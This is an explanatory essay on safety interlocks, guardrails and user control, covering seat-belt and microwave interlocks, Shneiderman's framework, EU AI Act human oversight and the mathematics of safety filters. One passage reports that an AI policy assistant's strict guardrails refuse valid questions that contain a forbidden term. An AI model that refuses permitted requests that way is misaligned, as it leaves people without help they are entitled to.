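# Safety guardrails and interlocks that leave users in control

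## What interlocks, guardrails, control and the sense of agency are

An interlock is a device or a piece of software that makes an action impossible until a stated condition holds. For example, a microwave oven will not run with its door open. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Microwave ovens*, the US standard for ovens made since October 1971, requires each oven to have at least two working interlocks. At least one must be out of reach of any finger and of any object pushed ten centimetres straight in. If a monitored interlock fails, the oven must stop working until someone repairs it. The FDA, which enforces the standard, says on its page *Microwave Ovens* that the microwaves stop the moment the user releases the latch or opens the door. Users cannot override these protections, but few would want to, because they already close the door to heat food.

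The US government tried the same idea on cars. From August 1973, the federal road safety agency required every 1974-model passenger car to have an ignition interlock, which let the engine start only with the driver in the seat and the front belts pulled out or latched. Belt use rose at first. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a review of seat-belt technology, reports a count at 138 sites in which 59 percent of drivers in 1974 models wore a belt, against 28 percent in 1973 models, which had only a buzzer and a light. But the interlock also made many drivers feel controlled, according to a Marist Poll retrospective. Many of them disconnected it, and in 1974 Congress barred the agency from requiring it.

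Shutting the oven door and fastening a seat belt each take only a second or two. But the oven's interlock blocks something almost nobody wants to do, while the car's blocked something most drivers did every day. The car's interlock also blocked harmless actions, such as letting the engine idle without a belt on. The design problem is to stop the dangerous action while leaving people in control of the rest and aware that they are in control.

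### Interlocks, guardrails and overrides

Machine builders use the word interlock narrowly. *Safety of machinery* (ISO, 2024), an international standard, defines it as a device that prevents hazardous machine functions under specified conditions, generally while a guard such as a fence or cover is open.

Interlocks can be mechanical, electrical or software-based. In a mechanical interlock, a solid part blocks the movement. Some electric kilns, for instance, use a trapped key. The power switch holds the key to the kiln door while the power is on, so the operator has to switch the power off to remove it. A plunger then keeps the switch off until the operator relocks the door and returns the key. In an electrical interlock, opening a door moves a switch or trips a sensor, which breaks the circuit. In a software interlock, a program checks that a condition is met before it passes a command on,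 and only the program can block the command.

That last difference mattered in the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine involved in six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and separate protective circuits. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, did not duplicate all of them in the new machine and relied more on software. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, report that the older machine's software had related faults, which nobody noticed until after the accidents because the hardware interlocks had kept them from hurting anyone. They describe a circuit, included in the manufacturer's later repairs, that detects an unsafe level of radiation and halts the beam after one pulse, whatever the software does. Thirty years later, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25*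 that software still often replaced hardware interlocks in medical devices, aircraft and nuclear plants.

A *guardrail* is any built-in limit, warning, check or refusal meant to keep a user's action within safe bounds, and an interlock is the strictest kind. Writers on artificial intelligence often use the word slightly differently. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) defines guardrails as technical, procedural and ethical boundaries on the AI system's behaviour, without mentioning the user. In practice the two senses overlap, because a chatbot's refusal both limits the program's output and stops the user.

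An *override* is a feature the designer includes to let the user set a protection aside in a particular case. Even for guards that lock shut, the ISO standard covers escape and emergency releases. The standard uses *defeat* to mean unofficially disabling or bypassing an interlock, by hand or with objects at hand such as coins, adhesive tape or string.

### How much choice a protection leaves

Protections can be ranked by how much freedom they leave the user. The mildest is *information*, such as the label on US microwave ovens against running them with an object caught in the door, which the user is free to ignore. A *warning* comes at the moment of danger, like the buzzer and light in 1972-model cars, which stayed on for at least a minute if the driver put the car in gear without wearing a seat belt. *Confirmation* holds the action back until the user approves it, as with the prompt that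 appears before a computer permanently deletes a file.

A *soft limit* warns or resists, but the user can pass it with deliberate effort. UL Standards & Engagement, a US standards organisation, describes one for microwave oven doors that is intended to prevent burns and scalds to children. Opening the door takes two distinct operations, such as twisting and pushing. On an oven with touch controls, the user can press two different pads, but not the same pad twice. A *hard limit*, called a hard stop in hospital software, is one the user cannot pass in normal operation. The oven's door interlock is a hard limit. The ignition interlock was too, though cutting a wire disabled it.

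The far end is *automatic takeover*, in which the machine replaces the user's action with its own or acts without one. Some car makers once fitted a motorised shoulder belt that ran along a track above the door and put itself on. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) proposes a guardrail of this type for AI agents, based on a safety filter, an idea from control engineering. A monitor evaluates each action the agent proposes, and when it detects an unsafe one, a fallback program substitutes a safe one. According to the paper, existing guardrails for language models typically detect the danger but leave open what to do next.

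The evidence from seat belts suggests that the milder steps achieved little. The Transportation Research Board judges the publicity campaigns of the late 1960s and early 1970s largely ineffective. In the 138-site count, 25 percent of drivers wore belts in 1972 cars with a buzzer, compared with 23 percent in 1972 cars without one. Only the hard limit made a large difference. The increase from 28 to 59 percent compares different model years, so it is not the result of a controlled trial. However, a second count in 19 cities found a larger increase, from 28 to 67 percent, before drivers' workarounds gradually eliminated the gain.

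Resentment does not rise steadily along the same scale, though. In a 1978 national survey, Americans preferred automatic crash protection, by two to one, to policies that forced them to buckle up, whether through an interlock or a fine. So a takeover that required nothing of them was more welcome than a hard limit that did. Which action the designer blocks also matters. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* reports a more recent survey in which over 80 percent supported stronger reminders and 32 percent supported an ignition interlock. Yet more than half said they would support an interlock on the gearshift over other types. A gearshift interlock lets the driver start the engine and blocks only the dangerous part. The scale describes the choice left at a single moment, but the burden on the user over a year depends just as much on how often the protection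 acts and how often the user had a good reason for the blocked action.

### Actual control and the sense of agency

*Actual control* is how far the user's choices determine what the system does. An observer can test for it without asking the user, by changing the choice, holding everything else fixed and seeing whether the outcome changes. Actual control is narrower than autonomy. *How does HCI Understand Human Autonomy and Agency?* (2023), a review of research on human-computer interaction, discusses accounts on which autonomy involves a person's goals, values and identity as well as causal influence.

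The *sense of agency* is the user's feeling of causing and steering what happens. Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014), in *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, define it as the experience of controlling both one's body and the external environment. *The Senses of Agency and Ownership*, another review, describes it as the feeling people express when they say they are the one in control of a car. Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, gives the example of a person who flips a light switch and feels that they made the room brighter.

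With the light switch, control and feeling go together. They need not.

| | The person feels in control | The person does not feel in control |
|---|---|---|
| **The person's choice determines the outcome** | Someone flips a switch and the room brightens | Players at a Ouija board push the pointer and believe it moves by itself |
| **The person's choice does not determine the outcome** | A gambler bets more when starting the bet in person, at the same odds | A player presses a key and the computer picks the direction at random |

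The Association for Psychological Science's *The Mind's Self-Portrait* takes the Ouija board example from the psychologist Daniel Wegner, who called such cases automatisms. His explanation also applies to the gambler. As Harvard University's *Conscious Will and Apparent Mental Causation* summarises it, people feel they are the source of an action when they think of it beforehand and know of no other source. Both conditions can hold or fail regardless of whether the person caused the action. In *Clever Hands*, Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow found that people answering questions on someone else's behalf could draw on their own knowledge to answer correctly while crediting the answers to the other person. Expectation also affects the sense of agency. Limerick and colleagues describe work by Sato and Yasuda in which people disowned results of their own actions that differed from their predictions,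 and took credit for outside events that matched their predictions.

Guardrails put a machine between the command and the result. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) studied this arrangement in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, using a simple online game with fifty players. The player pressed the left or right arrow key, the computer spoke the chosen direction aloud, and a ghost on the screen then moved that way, winning or losing ten points. Players had full control of the direction and went for the points in over 99 percent of trials. When asked afterwards, they mostly judged that they had caused the ghost to move. But intentional binding, an indirect measure based on the perceived shortening of the interval between a voluntary action and its effect, showed a feeling of agency over the computer's spoken word and none over the ghost. In another condition,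 players could press only the space bar and the computer chose the direction at random. They then mostly judged that they had not caused the movement, but the indirect measure was about the same.

So the players' considered judgement followed their actual control, but the indirect measure did not. The indirect result needs some caution, because the interval that ended with the ghost's movement began with the computer's voice, and so seems poorly suited to measuring how players felt about their own key presses. Kong also points out that binding may reflect causality or predictability as well as intention, and that indirect measures and direct questions often give uncorrelated results. It is safest to treat "feeling in control" as at least two things, an immediate feeling and a later judgement, and to check which one a study measured.

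### Why designers care about both

The practical reason is that users switch off or work around what they resent. Letters on file at NHTSA, the road safety agency behind the ignition interlock, show how fast this can happen. By February 1974, halfway through the first model year, a firm was writing to new-car owners about their interlocks. One recipient in New Jersey complained to his congressman that the firm was making money from ways to get round the law. ISO's standard now has a clause on designing machines so that people have less motive to defeat the interlock.

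Actual control also serves safety, because protections can be wrong and a person without control cannot correct them. *Carolina Guide* (2026), a paper on an AI assistant for questions about university policy, describes a mild form of this problem. Strict guardrails often produce dead-end refusals when a valid question contains a forbidden term. The designers' remedy is to search for related permitted material and suggest other ways to ask the question. This lets the user continue without loosening the limit, although the paper leaves it to future studies to test whether users follow the suggestions.

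People also value control for its own sake. One of Ben Shneiderman's rules of interface design, which Limerick and colleagues quote, is based on people's strong desire to feel that they are in charge of the system and that it responds to them. This desire concerns the sense of agency, so a designer could satisfy it with a button connected to nothing, though that would not help the student whose question was refused. A designer can also make the opposite mistake of giving people control they do not feel, and they may then not take responsibility for the result. Didion and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a little friction could help by making users stop and think about what they are ordering.

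Two early studies of the seat-belt buzzer show why it takes more than one kind of evidence to find out which designs manage all this. The Transportation Research Board reports that drivers of rental cars used belts on 23 percent of trips with no reminder and on about half of trips with a buzzer and light. Another team found no significant effect in privately owned cars, so the rental figures alone would have made the buzzer look more successful than it was. The results differed partly because people are less likely to tamper with a rental car than with their own. A third of the rental drivers said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car.

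Every other method has gaps too. A mathematical proof can establish what a protection guarantees under its assumptions, but not whether a driver will put up with it. Laboratory experiments isolate the sense of agency, but mostly with key presses and tones, and Kong lists the simplicity of these tasks among the field's main weaknesses. Simulator and robot studies use more realistic tasks, but without the real danger. Controlled trials compare real users with and without a protection, but usually for one product in one setting. Field and usage records show what people do with their own machines over months or years, but seldom why they do it. Accident reports give the most detailed explanations of how a protection failed, but they don't cover the times it worked.

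## Design theory: whether more protection must mean less control

Designers have long tended to assume that users lose whatever control a machine takes over. The best-known version of this idea is a ten-level scale for dividing control between a person and a computer, from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people control underwater vehicles from a distance. At level 1 the person does everything without help. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, narrows them to a few, or suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it in time. From level 7 it acts by itself and the person learns less and less about what it did, until at level 10 it ignores the person altogether.

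On a single scale like this, more automation always means less human control. Protections are also ranked on a single scale, from information to automatic takeover, so it seems that users must give up some control for each gain in safety.

Guardrails fit the scale awkwardly, though. At its middle levels, the computer proposes an action and the person approves or vetoes it, whereas an interlock can block an action the person tries to take.

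### Shneiderman's two dimensions

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman was arguing for user control by 1997, when he publicly debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab. He wanted software that users understand and direct, while Maes wanted software agents that take the initiative because they know what interests the user. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) argues against putting human control and automation at opposite ends of a single scale, as Shneiderman admits his own textbook had done. It puts them on two separate axes, so a device can be high on both. One of its examples is pain relief in hospital, where the danger is an overdose.

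| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Bicycles, pianos. For pain: the patient squeezes a trigger for each dose, and an interlock prevents overdoses | Elevators, digital cameras. For pain: the patient squeezes a trigger, and software sets a safe dose from sensor readings and the patient's condition |
| **Low human control** | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines. For pain: a drip delivers a fixed amount | Airbags, pacemakers. For pain: a machine chooses the doses from sensor readings and the time of day |

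Shneiderman wants high levels of both human control and automation for complex tasks in changing conditions, but not for every device. An airbag needs to be automatic because it has to fire before a person could decide anything, while bicycles and pianos need little automation because people use them partly for the pleasure of mastering them. In the example of the pain medication pump, the best design would also explain to patients why it limits their medication, and staff in a control centre would monitor hundreds of pumps and review their records.

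He also marks excessive automation and excessive human control as danger zones at the edges of the diagram. His main example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner with an automatic system that the manual did not mention and that pilots had not learned to switch off. Excessive human control lets people make deadly mistakes, and his remedies are largely interlocks. A breath test can stop a drunk driver from starting the car. A jet's reverse thrusters engage only once a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground. A self-cleaning oven stays locked above 600°F (about 315°C). He adds that badly designed interlocks annoy people, as when cars lock their doors too often.

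An ordinary elevator has several of the other features Shneiderman recommends. The button lights up to confirm the request, a display shows which floor the car has reached, and firefighters and movers have override controls. He also wants actions to be quick, incremental and reversible, and he wants audit trails, like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that people can study failures and near misses. A display helps users before they act, and an undo button helps them just after a mistake. An audit trail helps engineers improve the next version, but it doesn't help a user whom the machine has just stopped.

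### The argument, premise by premise

Shneiderman's case comes down to four steps:

1. On the single scale, more automation always means less human control.
2. Some devices, such as thermostats and digital cameras, are highly automated and still give their users a lot of control.
3. So the two can vary separately, and a designer can raise both.
4. Devices that are high on both are more likely to be reliable, safe and trustworthy, so designers should usually aim for them.

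This is a little unfair to the single scale. A computer already reaches level 2 by only listing the options, which takes no decision away from anyone. Researchers have also used the middle of such scales to keep people involved. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) discusses intermediate levels as an alternative to giving each task wholly to the person or wholly to the machine. Shneiderman reports that Sheridan himself was surprised in 2000 at how seriously people had taken the level descriptions. Most importantly, the scale describes who makes one decision, and using a camera involves many. A designer can accept the scale for each decision and still think the camera as a whole gives its user a lot of control.

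The thermostat refutes the general rule. The resident picks a temperature and the device holds the room there, which gives the resident more actual control than a heater that is only on or off. The automation adds to control because it works towards a target that the user set.

The theory provides no measure of either axis, so it is harder to say how far this result extends. Shneiderman's paper lists anti-lock brakes both beside airbags, as a device with little human control, and among its examples of high control with high automation. Both placements make sense. The driver can't control the brake pressure within a fraction of a second, but over the whole stop the driver keeps traction and gets more of what they wanted. Spell-checkers are also hard to place. Shneiderman says that their designers take care to preserve user control, whereas *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review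 of frameworks for human-AI collaboration, places a word processor with a spell-checker low on both axes.

Shneiderman lists objective measures of control and autonomy as future work. Without them, the last step of his argument is hard to test, because an admirer can describe any successful product as high in both control and autonomy. He supports that step with examples of well-liked products and well-known disasters, but does not compare how often devices in each quadrant fail.

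### Conflicts over the same control

Guardrails sometimes have to protect people from their own choices, which a thermostat doesn't do. Most of the examples in Shneiderman's *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems* (2022) avoid this problem by dividing the task between the person and the machine. Camera users choose the composition, the zoom and the moment, and are usually happy to leave aperture and colour balance to the camera. Drivers choose the route and the speed, while the car handles most of the parking. Shneiderman also divides control by time, with NASA's Mars rovers steering around obstacles by themselves and controllers on Earth choosing the destinations.

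Such divisions reduce the number of conflicts but do not settle those that remain. For example, Shneiderman lists selecting the speed as one of the driver's tasks, but he also warns about excessive human control and says that automation may sometimes need to prevent excessive speed. He asks whether cars should refuse to go more than 20 miles per hour above the speed limit. He thinks this would save many lives, but he imagines a parent racing to hospital with an injured child, and he leaves the question open as a difficult trade-off. If the limiter holds the car back while that parent presses the pedal, only one of them can determine the speed, so the single scale describes this case correctly.

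The pain pump suggests a better defence of his view. In the simpler trigger design, the interlock typically blocks further doses for 6 to 10 minutes after each one and caps the total over one to four hours. A patient who squeezes the trigger during the lockout cannot get another dose. But without the lockout, a hospital could hardly hand over the trigger, and the patient would be back on a fixed drip. The interlock therefore leaves the patient with less control than an unlimited trigger would, but more than the drip allows. The 1974 seat-belt interlock offered drivers no such gain, because they could already start their cars whenever they liked, and that may be part of why they resented it.

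Dividing the task, then, still leaves a trade-off, but only when the user wants one thing and the protection enforces another. How much control users lose depends on how often this happens, how much is at stake for them, and whether they can override the protection. A limiter set exactly at the speed limit would be no more automated than one set 20 miles per hour above it, but it would restrict drivers far more often. A soft limit, such as a pedal that resists and then yields to a hard push, would allow both the parent and any driver who is merely late to go faster.

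### Published criticism

In *On Autonomy and Meaning in Human-Automation Interaction*, Sadeghian and Hassenzahl (2023) see an "inherent conflict" between giving people control and having automation that largely controls itself. In their view, human-centred models such as Shneiderman's don't really resolve this conflict and simply demand less powerful automation. A *Book Review* (2022) from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), though sympathetic to Shneiderman, gives them some support. It describes his goal as the most automation that still allows the highest level of human supervision. On that reading, human control limits automation, so the two axes are not fully independent.

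This objection is weaker for guardrails than it sounds. An interlock on a jet's thrusters has one narrow job, and nobody wants it to be more autonomous than that. The objection matters more for products whose whole appeal is that they act alone. Sadeghian and Hassenzahl quote Maes, who said that she would not fix her car's engine even with a perfect interface, because she wants someone else to do it. Shneiderman can answer that people who choose to delegate a task, and can take it back, are still exercising control. He makes a similar point about automated parking, which drivers can choose whether to use. That answer doesn't cover a protection that the user never chose and cannot switch off.

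Sadeghian and Hassenzahl also object that the framework relies on people to supervise machines, which people do badly. They get bored, tired and distracted, and their skills fade. The driver of a highly automated car may have only a few seconds to look up, understand the situation and steer. Shneiderman acknowledges this problem and suggests alerts and immediate feedback to keep people vigilant. Interlocks largely avoid it because the person drives and the machine, which doesn't get bored, does the monitoring.

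Finally, they cite a study in which adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead, made drivers experience the car as something separate from themselves. Drivers found it supportive, but driving meant less to them. Shneiderman uses cruise control as an example of automation that gives drivers better control of their speed. Both can be right, since he is describing actual control and they are describing an experience. The vertical axis of his diagram does not separate the two, and it may need to separate even more. In *Toward Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) build on his framework and report that the sense of control in work with AI has four components, including the freedom to act on one's own will and the ability to control events and teammates effectively.

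### Human control in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. *Human-controllable AI* (2025), which draws on Shneiderman's framework, describes a case these powers should prevent, in which a diagnostic system recommends the wrong treatment because of biased training data and no clinician can override it.

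The article gives these powers to the people assigned to oversee the system, who are not always the people the system affects. With a hiring system, someone at the employer would have these powers, not the applicant. The requirement also applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so people can disagree about how much control is enough.

That qualification matters when the AI system is itself the guardrail. The act's amended definition of a safety component includes any component whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Such AI systems in regulated products can count as high-risk, and overseers would then need a way to override the protection. No court has had reason to decide whether a hard limit could still be "appropriate and proportionate", because Article 14 does not apply yet.

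The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the article without changing its wording, partly because the technical standards were late. The article will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists systems used in employment, education and biometrics among these. The article will apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. For industrial machines, the Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

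No record yet shows whether Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives anyone real control. The article makes people supervisors, so the problem of human vigilance fully applies to it. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes an expert who warned that too many people see human oversight as a panacea.

### What the theory predicts

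In a journal commentary later in 2020, Shneiderman wrote that he expected others to challenge his ideas and to validate them with quantitative and qualitative research. His recommendations imply, though he did not spell it out, that guardrails should take little control away from users if their interventions are small, timely, visible and reversible.

If the size of an intervention matters, a protection that slightly alters a command should take away less control than one that replaces it. Engineers who build safety filters try to change an unsafe command as little as possible. Timing should matter too. Users are more likely to agree with an intervention just before the danger than with an earlier one, and fewer of these late interventions will turn out to be needless. But keeping interventions small conflicts with delaying them, because a car that brakes late has to brake hard. Experiments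 would need to vary size and timing separately to find out which matters more to users.

On Shneiderman's view, people should feel more in control when the machine shows what it did. On Wegner's account, however, a light that signals each correction could weaken that feeling, because it also shows users that something else made the correction. This could happen even while the light helps them understand and correct the machine.

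If the theory is right, users who can undo or override an intervention should report more control and disable the protection less often than users who cannot, even if they rarely use the override. If they disable it just as often, or if a small, visible correction reduces users' sense of agency as much as a complete takeover does, the theory is wrong about how control feels, though it may still be right about actual control.

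## The mathematics of changing a user's command as little as possible

An intervention that comes late has to be large, and for a moving machine engineers can calculate how large using the theory of safety filters. A safety filter has a monitor that checks each command, a fallback that supplies a safe one, and an intervention mechanism that determines when and how the fallback applies. The intervention mechanism is the part that a human user feels, but according to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), researchers have given it relatively little attention, and most existing filters intervene either fully or not at all.

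### From a list of failures to a safe set

The designer first defines the *failure set*, the states in which the system has already failed. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for a racing simulator, where a car has failed if it is off the track or touching another car. The designer then chooses a *safety margin*, g, which is negative inside the failure set. In the racing filter, g is the distance to the edge of the track or to the nearest opponent, whichever is smaller.

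A car can have a positive margin and still be certain to crash. Suppose it is heading straight for a wall, and g is its distance from the wall. If its brakes can slow it by at most 8 m/s², it needs 25 m to stop from 20 m/s. If it is 20 m from the wall at that speed, g is still positive, but nothing can prevent the crash. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes the fundamental problem of safety-critical control this way: an action that breaks no rule now can make failure unavoidable later.

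The filter therefore uses the *value*, V(x), where x is the state of the system. Here, the state is the car's distance and speed. V is the smallest margin that will occur if the best evasive action starts now. For this car the best action is full braking, so V is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance, or distance − speed²/16. For the car that can no longer stop in time, V is 20 − 25 = −5 m. The *safe set* is all states where V is at least 0.

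Most machines have no such formula. Engineers find V by working backwards from the failures, using the rule that the value of a state is the smaller of its present margin and the best value the machine can reach in one time step. An exact calculation has to cover every combination of speeds, positions and angles, so the work grows exponentially with the number of variables. According to Oh and colleagues, even the best exact methods can typically handle at most six variables. Describing their racing car's situation took 133, so they trained a neural network for over three weeks to estimate V.

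A filter also has to evaluate a command before the machine carries it out. It uses Q(x,u), the worst margin that will occur if the command u runs for one time step and the best evasive action follows. V is the Q of the best available command.

### Two ways to intervene

The *last-resort filter* does nothing while V is above 0. When V reaches 0, it replaces the user's command entirely with the fallback's.

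Oh and colleagues' *human-centred filter* picks, at every time step, the command closest to the user's that satisfies

Q(x,u) ≥ gamma × V(x).

Gamma, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, sets the share of the current value that must remain after the step. If a user's command leaves at least that share, it passes through unchanged.

This keeps the car safe as long as V isn't negative at the start. The best evasive command has a Q equal to V, which is at least gamma times V, so at least one command passes the test. Any command that passes leads to a state whose value is at least gamma times V. That value isn't negative either, so the same argument applies at every later step. The proof works for every permitted gamma, so the designer can choose gamma to suit the user.

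The idea behind gamma comes from *control barrier functions*, whose history Ames, Coogan and colleagues trace to the 1940s in *Control Barrier Functions* (2019). The mathematician Nagumo showed that a system stays inside a set if and only if the function that defines the set does not decrease at its boundary. Some later methods required that the function never decrease anywhere. That is safe but far too strict, because the car would have to brake fully as soon as it faced a wall, however far away. A control barrier function can decrease, but only at a limited rate, and the limit tightens as the system nears the boundary. Oh and colleagues prove that V itself can serve as the barrier function. Hand-designed barrier functions often protect a smaller set, so they rule out some safe states.

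### A car, a wall and three settings

Suppose the car is 50 m from the wall and moving at 20 m/s, and the driver isn't braking. V is 50 − 20²/16 = 25 m. After another half second without braking, the car is 40 m from the wall at the same speed, and V is 15 m.

With a gamma of 0.8 and a time step of half a second, V may fall only to 0.8 × 25 = 20 m, but the driver's command would take it to 15 m. Braking at a rate a for half a second leaves a V of 15 + 1.375a − a²/64, which equals 20 when a is about 3.8 m/s². The filter therefore brakes at that rate, a little under half the brakes' maximum. With a gamma of 0.5, V may fall to 12.5 m, so the filter does nothing yet. The last-resort filter does not act until the car is 25 m from the wall, 1.25 seconds after the start, and then brakes at 8 m/s².

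Repeating the calculation until the car has almost stopped, with a driver who never brakes, gives the following results.

| Filter | Starts braking | Braking at first | Hardest braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma 0.95 | At once | 6.9 m/s² | 6.9 m/s² |
| Gamma 0.8 | At once | 3.8 m/s² | 4.8 m/s² |
| Gamma 0.5 | After 0.5 s | 1.9 m/s² | 7.2 m/s² |
| Last-resort | After 1.25 s | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² |

The choice is mostly between braking earlier and more gently or later and harder. Every filter that stops this car must remove the same 20 m/s, so the filters differ only in how they spread the braking over time. The gentlest possible response is to brake steadily at 4 m/s² from the start, and a gamma of 0.8 comes close to that. Raising gamma further stops helping. At 0.95, the filter preserves the spare distance so strictly that it brakes hard unnecessarily.

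### Choosing gamma

Safety doesn't settle the choice of gamma, so somebody has to decide what else matters. Oh and colleagues first tried different gammas themselves and liked 0.7. They then had an automated driver race with ten versions of the filter, with gammas from 0 to 0.9, for ten minutes each. Higher gammas made the ride smoother but changed the driver's inputs more on average. The team scaled one measure of input change and two of smoothness to the same range and added them with equal weights, and 0.7 again did well. That score depends on the team's choice of equal weights, and the automated driver couldn't report whether it felt in control.

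Gamma's effect also depends on the time step, so copying a value from one machine to another can make a gentle filter abrupt. Oh and colleagues' system ran 30 times a second. At that rate, a filter with a gamma of 0.7 would not intervene in the wall example until V had fallen to about 2.2 m, only a tenth of a second before the last-resort filter would. It would need a gamma of about 0.985 to match 0.8 per half second. The comparison with their racing filter is rough, because their learned value gives less weight to margins further in the future.

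*On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) compares early and late filters on a simulated blimp flying between obstacles under automatic control. A cautious setting sent the blimp on a long, curving route to its goal, while a bolder one let it pass closer to the obstacles and gave better results overall. The paper recommends intervening fairly late, but gradually. That advice suits a machine designed to save time and energy, but a person who hates jolts might prefer earlier intervention.

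People are likely to differ on how aggressively a filter should intervene. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) makes this easier to adjust by controlling it with a single parameter. *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control* (2026) proposes learning such parameters for each user instead of tuning them by hand. Its filter calculates a safe command and pushes back on the operator's hand in proportion to the difference between that and the operator's command. It never changes the command itself, and the operator can push through the resistance. The same mathematics can therefore produce a soft limit as well as a hard one, although a soft limit loses the safety guarantee.

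### Why "least restrictive" need not feel that way

Engineers often call the last-resort filter *least restrictive*. Borquez and colleagues explain that it follows the original command everywhere except at the boundary of the safe set. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a review, similarly compares filters by the set of states in which they stay inactive. The last-resort filter ranks first by that standard because it acts only when waiting any longer would make it impossible to keep the system safe.

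This standard counts the states in which the user is free but doesn't measure what happens to the user in the others. At the boundary, the last-resort filter discards all the driver's commands, including safe steering. Borquez and colleagues describe a milder version that also waits for the boundary but then picks the safe command closest to the driver's. This version corresponds to a gamma of 0. It would hardly help in the wall example, because the only safe command at the boundary is full braking.

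Which filter restricts a person less also depends on the person. A driver who plans to wait half a second and then brake at 6 m/s² would stop 6.7 m short of the wall. Neither the last-resort filter nor a filter with a gamma of 0.5 would interfere, but one with a gamma of 0.8 would brake at once, which the driver would rightly consider needless. For a driver who has not seen the wall, the same early braking is the gentlest help available. A filter that receives only the current command can't distinguish these two drivers, since neither is braking yet.

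Ames and colleagues use the similar phrase "minimally restrictive" differently, to mean that, under reasonable assumptions, a suitable limit on the rate of approach exists whenever some controller can keep the system in the safe set. The limit a designer picks may still interfere more than necessary. They also describe their filter as minimally invasive, because it makes the smallest safe change to the command at each moment. Over a whole drive, these changes can add up to a lot of interference.

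None of these definitions includes surprise, which may matter more to a driver than the number of interventions. In a simulator study by Oh and colleagues, drivers felt more in control with the human-centred filter than with the last-resort one, even though the human-centred filter intervened more often. No one could have predicted this result from the mathematics alone, because it has no term for how drivers feel.

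### A guarantee about a model

The safety proof applies to the car described by the equations, and the real car may brake less well. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes can manage only 6 m/s², while the filter still assumes 8. The last-resort filter starts braking 25 m from the wall, but the car now needs 33 m to stop, so it hits the wall at 10 m/s. With a gamma of 0.5, it hits at about 5 m/s. With a gamma of 0.8, it stops in time because the filter never needs more than 4.8 m/s² of braking. Gamma makes no difference to safety if the equations are accurate, but intervening early leaves room for error when they aren't.

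Timing errors do similar damage. If the last-resort filter checks V only every half second, V shows a margin of 5 m after one second and −5 m after 1.5 seconds, and the car hits the wall at about 9 m/s. Borquez and colleagues saw a milder form of this in the blimp simulation, where both filters that waited for the boundary let the blimp clip obstacles slightly. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists what a filter needs besides correct mathematics: up-to-date measurements with known error bounds, corrections that the machine can carry out, and a fallback for when the calculation fails.

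A safety proof can allow for some error. The controller in *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints* (Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues, 2025) makes the smallest change to the user's input that keeps the system safe under any disturbance up to a stated size. The guarantee assumes that the machine obeys linear equations and that disturbances stay within that limit. It is a strong result for machines that fit these assumptions, but it would cover a wet road only if the designer had allowed for one.

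*Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026) explains that learning the values with neural networks makes the method practical for complex systems but sacrifices the formal guarantee. When Oh and colleagues searched all possible commands for the closest one that their learned Q rated as safe, the results were not safe enough. They now test 2,000 commands on a straight line between the driver's command and the fallback's. This brought failures close to zero, but the closest safe command on that line may not be the closest overall. If the fallback steers as well as brakes, the filter may add some steering when the driver only needed to brake.

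One remedy is to measure the errors while the machine runs. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) compares each prediction of Q with what happens next and uses the size of the errors to help decide whether to switch to the safe policy. This makes the filter more cautious where its predictions have been poor, so it intervenes more and leaves the user less freedom.

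### What the designer decides

Even a perfect value function protects only against failures the designer listed. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026), an operator wearing a headset moves a robot's arms to flip one of two neighbouring switches. The filter keeps the tool at least 5 cm from the other switch and leaves the selected one reachable. The designers set the 5 cm distance, and the operator selects the target. The filter can stop a slip of the hand from reaching the other switch, but if the operator selects the wrong switch, it will keep the tool away from the right one.

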